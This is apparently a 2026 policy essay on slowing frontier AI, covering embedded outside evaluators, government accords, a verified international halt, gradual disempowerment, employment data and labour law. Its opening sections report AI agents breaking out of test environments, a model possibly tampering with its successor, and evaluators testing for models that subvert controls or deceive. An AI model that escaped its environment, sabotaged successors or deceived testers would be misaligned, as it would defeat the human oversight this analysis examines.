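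These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks when it has lost control of its agents. They are poor evidence that developers can agree on a slower pace, because each company chose when to stop, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and no rival had to stop at the same time.

### Amodei's essay and the outside evaluators

By September some researchers who had expected AI to develop gradually were alarmed. One was Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

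Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* two days later, on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the appeal and promised that his company would admit them too, and Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted was the least burdensome of the three, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing its training.

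Evaluators could still supply the evidence that a later agreement would need. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model might also tamper with its successor while still in internal use. Apollo offers embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports its point about timing.

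Anthropic installed its evaluators first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR's November report was still heavily redacted.

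Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish its review of the company's chemical and biological risk assessment. Accenture, a consulting firm, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

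OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that the fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

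Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the arrangement falls short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

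The limits on conversation matter because employees often know where to look for problems. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators are less likely to detect a problem if employees avoid them.

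### What governments agreed

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it when they announced their evaluators, so it probably gave them a further reason to go ahead with them. It sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and in the table's terms its legal penalty for racing is zero.

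Other American authorities may impose penalties. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies. Such actions could make carelessness expensive, but they would do little to deter a developer that raced ahead without causing a visible incident.

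Competition between countries needs a different remedy, because an American court cannot fine a laboratory in China for training too fast. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the dialogue as established. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

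When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. A warning channel is useful even between rivals who keep racing, because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither government has publicly committed to slowing down.

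Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a wider agreement in evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, which the press reported the next day. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asks other countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public good.

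Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. By early December this was still a proposal. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that, by February, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months. If a doubling takes five months, those tasks will be about five times as long when the leaders meet. Extrapolating a year ahead from one kind of task is risky, but the trend would have to slow a great deal for a yearly summit to keep up with it.

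### An international halt and how to verify it

Some campaigners want to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit it. Four days later, Brakel (2026) demanded immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models. To enforce such a limit, an inspector would have to know what a company's AI agents are working on as well as how many it runs.

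Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a broader halt and explain how states might verify it. They want to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. Other states would join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions.

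The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new training runs as large as some already completed. People could continue to use current models.

States could check these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. It would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take around four years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations if they ran at about half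 their top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second each. A hundred hidden groups of that size could in principle reach it in about two weeks if they worked together. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the hundred groups would need chips worth about 50 million dollars. Inspectors would therefore have to find small sites as well as large data centres.

Inspectors at monitored sites would first have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. This distinction is less useful once AI does AI research, because an existing model running on permitted chips can look for better training methods. If such research doubled the efficiency of software every six months, then after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 1.6 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or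 would undermine verification. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an algorithm without leaving much trace, whereas satellites and grid operators can detect the power that data centres use. Inspectors would need to read research records and speak freely to staff, which OpenAI's assessors can do only within limits.

The proposal assumes that governments want the agreement, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. They think the agreement would have been technically sufficient when they wrote the proposal, but could become less effective as AI advances.

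### The objections

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calls the technology almost completely good, though he says it has some bad elements and people have to watch it. The most common argument for this position is competition with China. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They reply that both countries should stop together, and then bring in everyone else because the next developer might overtake them within a couple of years. The argument from competition therefore holds against a long pause by one country, but not against a joint halt that each can verify. Opponents can still doubt that either government would let the other's inspectors into its most sensitive laboratories.

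A slowdown would also delay benefits, including medical advances that could save lives. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss but think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far too high to accept. The size of that risk is a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences said that if AI comes to outperform people at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 10% or more. A halt is worth the delayed benefits only if researchers use the time to make AI more controllable, and nobody knows how quickly they could do that while the agreement kept them from training larger models.

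Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that the danger was close. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports his view that large language models are overrated and heading for a dead end, and that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest" to warn of a danger while building it. The charge against Amodei concerns his motives and doesn't settle how large the danger is. LeCun's view of language models would, if correct, make a halt unnecessary, but agents that break out of test environments can do damage well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

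In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued for developing it in the open. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the race and would lose sales if it slowed, but Huang's concern about concentrated power is reasonable. Safety rules that only rich companies can meet would protect those companies from competition. A general halt would not give the leading companies this advantage, because it would stop them too, but it would give a council led by Washington and Beijing authority over the world's advanced chips and some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider the present course more dangerous even in that respect, because whoever controls a much more capable AI could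 use it for mass surveillance and repression.

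## Gradual disempowerment: what happens when people are no longer needed for work

The attempts to slow AI in 2026 mostly responded to agents that broke out of their test environments and to developers that might race ahead. People could also lose control without a breakout or a race, if firms, governments and audiences keep choosing machines over people because the machines are cheaper or better. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could permanently end human influence even if no AI system ever seeks power. Their argument starts from why institutions have served people until now.

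### Why institutions have needed people

People influence economies, cultures and states on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence them without trying, because these systems have always needed human work and thought to run. This unplanned influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

People influence the economy through their wages. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms pay people for work the firms need, and people spend the money on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may come to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few tasks to move to. Households would then have less to spend, and firms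 would have less reason to make what they want.

Governments also need people. They tax workers and rely on officials, soldiers and police, any of whom can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces on his side. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil does, because it could also replace many police and officials.

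In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small. The case shows that machines can pick up and reproduce a cultural pattern, but it is weak evidence that culture could continue without a human audience, because people fascinated by Sydney did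 most of the spreading.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread damage as well as limit it. If the economy stopped serving people, voters could tax the machines, and if governments turned against their citizens, newspapers and protesters could resist. But the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both legislation and public opinion, and a company that grows rich by replacing workers could do the same.

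Even a well-meant remedy for job losses can weaken citizens' political power. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government now needs citizens less for taxes and labour, so they have less leverage from threatening to withhold either. They also depend on the government for their income, which it can threaten to cut off.

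Competition makes it hard to stop partway in delegating decisions to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster firm that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear a rival that has given machines more freedom. Firms and countries may go on delegating even if all of them would prefer to stop, as in the race between AI developers.

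Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they have less and less say in where the economy and the government are going. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot get even necessities, because businesses run by AI for AI outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

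The economic part of the argument is the most convincing, because an employer who no longer needs somebody's work has a reason to stop paying for it. The claim that political rights also depend on usefulness is more doubtful. Democracies give retired people pensions and health care and let them vote, even though they do no paid work. A defender of the theory can reply that pensioners live in a state run by workers who expect to grow old, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

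Norway is a better test of the comparison with rentier states. It has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. Establishing democracy first seems to matter. If so, the best time to strengthen democratic institutions is before governments come to depend on AI profits for revenue, and people can still reduce the danger that the theory describes.

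### Capital, votes and obedient machines

People could lose influence relative to AI systems even if they own the machines and prosper. Someone with enough shares in AI companies could lose her job and become richer, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership could keep people prosperous. But if an AI system manages her shares, chooses the companies and votes at their meetings, she receives the income and decides almost nothing. She could take back the decisions, but she would probably earn less than investors who left them to AI.

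Ownership also protects only people who own assets. Many people have little besides their ability to work, so they would need the state to give them a share of the profits. They would have to get that share by voting, but the dispute is about whether votes would still influence the state.

Elections could continue while voters lose influence over what governments do. If members of a parliament rely on AI to explain existing law, draft bills and predict their effects, voters can replace the members at the next election, but the new members will rely on the same systems. Voters would still have more power than Kulveit and colleagues sometimes suggest. A new majority could order a different system, publish the instructions given to the old one or pay independent experts to examine its advice. Voters keep this power as long as someone outside the system understands enough to tell them what to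 demand.

Another objection is that AI which does what people want would not disempower them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even when each system follows its instructions faithfully. A company's AI may cut staff and lobby against a tax because the company asked it to, and a rival's AI will do the same for the rival, but nobody has instructed any system to look after the combined effect on society.

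Obedient AI could still help people resist losing influence. It could explain a complicated bill to a voter, or warn a union that a new contract would make its members easy to replace. People would then be less likely to lose influence without noticing. But this help wouldn't remove the pressure to compete. Two firms may both understand where they are heading and still be afraid to stop first, so they need rules that bind them both.

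Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this assumption, both there and in a related scenario by Kasirzadeh. If progress stalled while people were still better at many kinds of work, institutions would still need them. METR's findings at Anthropic make an early stall look less likely, but they concern tasks that a program can grade, and much of the work that keeps a government or a hospital running can't be graded that way.

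Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could settle some of this: the share of GDP that goes to AI, separately from labour and other capital, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make. If both rose for years while governments remained as responsive to voters as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

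### What happens to wages

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 for a task that takes her an hour, and a machine can do it equally well for $2. If her employer keeps paying $20, a competitor can use machines and charge customers less. As long as anyone can add another machine at the same cost, pay for that task cannot stay far above $2. At $2 an hour, she would earn $4,000 for a full-time year of 2,000 hours. If she needs two hours for what the machine does in one, her time is worth only $1 an hour.

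Economists who expect people to remain employed often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery.

The same can hold for people and machines. Suppose a town has 1,000 machine-hours a day and cannot get more. Each machine-hour spent designing drugs earns $100, and there is enough of this work to keep all the machines busy. Using a machine for an hour of bookkeeping would save the bookkeeper's $20 wage but lose $100 worth of drug design. The town therefore keeps the bookkeeper, although a machine could do that hour of work for $2 in running costs.

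The bookkeeper's wage is safe only because machine time is scarce. If the town can buy unlimited machine-hours at $2 each, it can use one for bookkeeping without taking any away from drug design. She still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, so there may be work for her at some wage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she can live on it. A chip shortage would therefore protect wages as well as slow an intelligence explosion, though more efficient software would weaken both effects.

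The $2 ceiling applies to a task, and most jobs consist of many tasks. Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on a report that sells for $400, earning $40 an hour. A machine then becomes able to do nine of those hours of work for $2 each, or $18, and she does the remaining hour. Even if competition drives the price of a report down to $100, she keeps $82 for her hour, about twice her old pay. But each report now needs a tenth of the human time, so customers would have to buy ten times as many to keep every accountant busy. Once the machine can also do the last hour's work, the whole report costs $20 to produce and her hour is worth $2.

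A simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues shows the same pattern, with wages growing and then collapsing shortly before machines can do everything. So high wages during the transition are poor evidence that wages will stay high. Wages would not collapse for work that customers want a person to do, such as singing at a wedding or hearing a confession. How many people could live on such work depends on how much money the customers still have.

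### The first employment figures

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

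The 19% figure combines an 11% fall in employment in the exposed group with a 10% rise in the comparison group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). It doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. If those jobs grew for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of care workers, the gap overstates the harm AI has done.

An earlier version of the study reported a relative decline of 16%. That figure came from a regression, a statistical method that adjusts for other influences, while the update's 19% comes from a simpler descriptive comparison, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much the gap grew. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the patterns they first described in August 2025 have strengthened.

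Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but dispute that AI is the cause. The most detailed rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared how junior hiring changed in more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms. The jobs AI can help with are often jobs people can do from home, so the two effects are hard to separate. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

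The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) similarly reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI. Wu's study of graduates also produced a null result, but this is evidence against a large effect only if the estimate was precise enough to detect one.

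However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that their findings held when they excluded technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

The evidence favours remote work as a cause of the early decline but leaves open how much AI has added since. Measures of AI exposure estimate what AI could do in an occupation, which may be very different from how employers use it. When researchers estimate the effects of two overlapping causes together, the one they measure less accurately tends to look weaker than it is. Lambert and Schindler could check their result against the actual spread of remote work, and their university's summary, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (University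 of Warwick), calls for equally detailed data on AI use. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into tasks done on a screen, which made them easier to automate.

The 2025 data also differ from the simple wage example, because the adjustment came mainly through fewer jobs rather than lower pay. Employers may find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to cut its salary. Anyone who tracked only wages would then miss the first effects.

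The loss of junior posts matters for human control whatever its cause, because the people who check machines' work in ten years will need experience that they would normally gain in their first jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think a machine will take over the work, even if it can't yet. The employment figures fit this prediction but don't establish it, because employers would also hire fewer juniors if they found them hard to train remotely.

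### Brazil's promise to workers

Brazil's 1988 constitution mentions automation, unlike the dignity clauses of Germany, Italy and Ukraine. Its list of workers' rights in Article 7 includes, as item XXVII, a right to protection in the face of automation, "in the form of the law". This wording leaves the content of that protection to a statute, which Congress had still not passed decades later.

Brazil's prosecutor-general took the matter to the Supreme Court in an action for unconstitutional omission, a procedure for cases where the legislature has failed to do what the constitution requires. He argued that the state has a duty to protect fundamental rights adequately, which German law calls a protective duty, and that doing nothing did not meet that duty. He also wanted the law to protect workers' health, since people who work alongside machines may have to keep up with them.

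Both houses of Congress replied that they had considered many bills and that automation was hard to regulate because it affected so many occupations and the technology kept changing. The government's lawyer added that judges had no power to set Congress a deadline. At the hearing, Justice Cármen Lúcia told the rapporteur, Luís Roberto Barroso, that they had debated the clause in 1993 or 1994 with Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had proposed a bill on automation and later became president. Barroso didn't remember the debate but said he trusted her memory.

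In October 2025 the Supremo Tribunal Federal, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), ruled unanimously that Congress had breached the constitution and gave it 24 months to legislate. Barroso wrote in his vote that the clause defines a right and obliges the state to pass a law. The Court acknowledged that the clause might seem obsolete given the speed of technological change, but held that it still bound Congress because nobody had repealed it.

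The judgment gives workers much less than the clause seems to promise. The constitution also protects free enterprise and encourages technological development, so the Court held that protection against automation cannot mean limiting technological progress. It mentioned training and stronger support for the unemployed as possible measures. The order binds Congress but does not restrict employers, so until a statute exists, a clerk replaced by software cannot use the ruling to get her job back. Even the future statute will have to balance her interests against innovation.

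The clause still covers something that a right to a fair decision doesn't. It treats losing work to a machine as a harm in itself, even if the employer considered each dismissal carefully and was polite to everyone.

### California's human in the dismissal

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, protects workers against a different harm. From 1 July 2027, employers may not dismiss or discipline a worker solely on the output of an automated system. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. European law already contains a broader right against solely automated decisions.

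If an employer relies mainly, though not solely, on such a system, a person must corroborate the output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the reviewer must use the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must tell the worker that it relied mainly on the system and, on request, describe the personal data the system used.

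National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot dismiss her based on the flag. The rule would be useful even if the system were usually right, because a worker with an unusual record needs someone to look beyond the pattern.

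The law covers public and private employers of any size. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a violation may bring a civil penalty of $500, and the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstating the worker. Five hundred dollars is little to a large company, so reinstatement is probably the stronger deterrent. Some unions can waive the statute in a collective agreement that offers other protections. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

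SB 947 does not stop an employer from replacing people with AI. Suppose a company dismisses the woman with the timecards because of a software error, and later dismisses sixty clerks because AI can do their work. The law requires a person to check the facts in her case, but a manager can comply in full when dismissing the clerks by studying the costs and personally deciding that the company no longer needs them. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* similarly notes that the package mostly concerns AI used to start job cuts or monitor staff, rather than AI that does their work.

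A companion law, SB 951, does deal with replacement, but only by requiring employers to disclose it. California already makes larger employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must name the type of technology and the functions it will take over, and state at the top that it concerns a "technology displacement". The clerks will still lose their jobs, but they will know why, and the state will publish summaries that could help researchers separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

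Brazil's clause addresses the loss of the job but so far gives the worker no remedy. California does provide a remedy, but its protection covers only how the decision is made. A government worried about gradual disempowerment would need more than California's approach, since people could lose most of their economic influence through layoffs that a human manager had properly reviewed. But a rule that slowed the replacement of workers would have to overcome the Brazilian court's objection that a country cannot protect its workers by giving up technological progress.

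### Whether human worth depends on ability

A person no employer needs may still need a reason for others to listen to her, and whether she has one depends partly on where human worth comes from. Some accounts base it on a capacity, usually reason. Kant derived dignity from people's rational nature and from moral autonomy, the ability to give oneself moral rules. On this view, anyone who has the capacity counts fully, however clever they are, so a machine that reasons better than people would not outrank them.

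Basing dignity on a capacity can still exclude people, such as the young children in the objection that Ulgen notes. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, describe the opposite problem, that it could include machines. They cite the philosopher J. S. Gordon, who argues that an AI system could have dignity on Kant's terms if it acquired the right properties, and K. Mosakas, who adds that neither what a being is made of nor its origin determines whether it has dignity. On such a view, a sufficiently reflective machine might have dignity while a newborn did not.

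Other accounts give every human being equal status regardless of ability. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (papal teaching letter) by Leo XIV, belongs to the Christian tradition of seeing all people as images of God. The great advantage of that view here is that nothing a machine learns to do can reduce a person's worth. Readers who don't share the faith need another basis for equal status. They could regard it as a commitment people make to each other, for example in a constitution.

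Critics ask why being human should matter so much. Rueda and colleagues observe that the usual idea of dignity assumes humans are superior to other species, and that research on animals, and perhaps on AI, may make this assumption harder to defend. This objection weakens the claim that only humans have dignity, but not the claim that all humans have it equally, because a society can recognise new members without lowering the status of existing ones.

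Rueda and colleagues also doubt that dignity is a useful word in these debates. If dignity is inviolable, AI cannot endanger it, and people who say it does usually mean that somebody was treated as if they had no dignity. Rueda and colleagues would rather name the specific wrong, such as discrimination or a loss of autonomy. That works well for the worker with the timecards, who complains that the software made a mistake and nobody checked. It helps less with the sixty clerks, who may have suffered neither discrimination nor an error. Equal status explains why others still owe the clerks something, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will provide it once the economy no longer needs them.

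Legal personhood doesn't require dignity, so whether machines should become legal persons is a separate question. A company is a legal person that can own property and appear in court, even if nobody believes it has inherent worth. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as making it easier to assign liability, from inherent reasons, which concern what a being deserves. He concludes that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

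The instrumental case for giving AI systems legal personhood is weaker than the comparison with companies suggests. People make a company's decisions, whereas even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that an injured pedestrian should sue the car, which has no assets. Personhood isn't needed for contracts either, because the law already treats contracts made by software as the acts of the people who use it. Chesterman would instead strengthen those people's duties, for example by requiring them to oversee their systems and set money aside for any harm.

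The inherent case for machine personhood draws on the fact that the law once wrongly denied full personhood to slaves and married women. Chesterman warns against the comparison because slaves and wives were people whose experience the law ignored, whereas a machine that talks like a person may only be imitating one. This objection would be much weaker if researchers found good evidence that a machine could suffer. The machine might then deserve protection even if it had no right to own anything.

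Machine personhood affects gradual disempowerment most directly through ownership. A legal person can hold shares, hire workers and pay for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues already consider the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves. If states allowed this openly, a growing part of the economy could belong to no human, and people could no longer count on owning the machines that had replaced them.

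## The German ruling on hijacked aircraft: when a person is treated as a mere object

In Germany, the principle of equal human worth can stop the state from killing a few people to save many. Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Although the case involved decisions by ministers and fighter pilots rather than machines, German lawyers and ethicists still rely on it when they ask what a driverless car may do in a crash, because the Court explained when the state turns a person into a mere object.

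### The law and the first ground against it

On 5 January 2003, sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a phone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. The man turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after he got his call.

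Parliament responded to both events with the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Pilots first had to warn a hijacked aircraft and try to redirect it. If that failed, they could force it to land or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed them to shoot it down only if someone apparently intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order.

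Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the section. They flew often, and the Court agreed that they could bring the case before the section was used against a plane they were on.

The Federal Constitutional Court's first ground for striking the section down was that the federal legislature lacked the power to enact it, as *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) summarises. The federal states handle most policing in Germany, and the constitution lets the armed forces help them in a disaster. The Court held that the armed forces may then use only the kind of equipment the police have, which excludes military weapons. If a disaster affects several states, the whole federal cabinet must also approve the deployment, but the Act let a single minister decide when time was short, as it nearly always would be.

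This ground was enough to void section 14(3). In 2012 the full Court relaxed its position by accepting the use of military weapons in exceptional emergencies of catastrophic scale, but it did not reopen the question of dignity. When the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the rest of the Act in 2013, it treated the challenge to section 14(3) as moot because the provision no longer existed.

### Why the Court refused to weigh the passengers' lives

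The second ground was the right to life together with human dignity. The right to life alone would not have settled the case, because a statute may limit that right, and saving thousands of people on the ground might justify the limit. The Court therefore asked whether shooting down the aircraft would also violate the passengers' dignity, which is absolute.

The court used the object formula, which goes back to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people routinely use each other. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver has agreed to the trip and can refuse the next one. In the 1950s the constitutional scholar Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea into a legal test. Under his formula, the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual person to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. Because the formula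 describes violations of dignity, judges could apply it without first agreeing on what dignity is.

In the Court's version, the state may not treat people in a way that calls into question their status as subjects, who determine their own lives and hold rights. The hijackers have already taken control from the passengers and crew. If the air force shoots, these people can neither escape nor influence what happens, and the state alone decides whether they live. The Court concluded that the state would be killing them "as a means to save others".

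After that finding, the number of people on the ground could not change the result. The same rule applies whether an airliner is heading for a full stadium or a small office.

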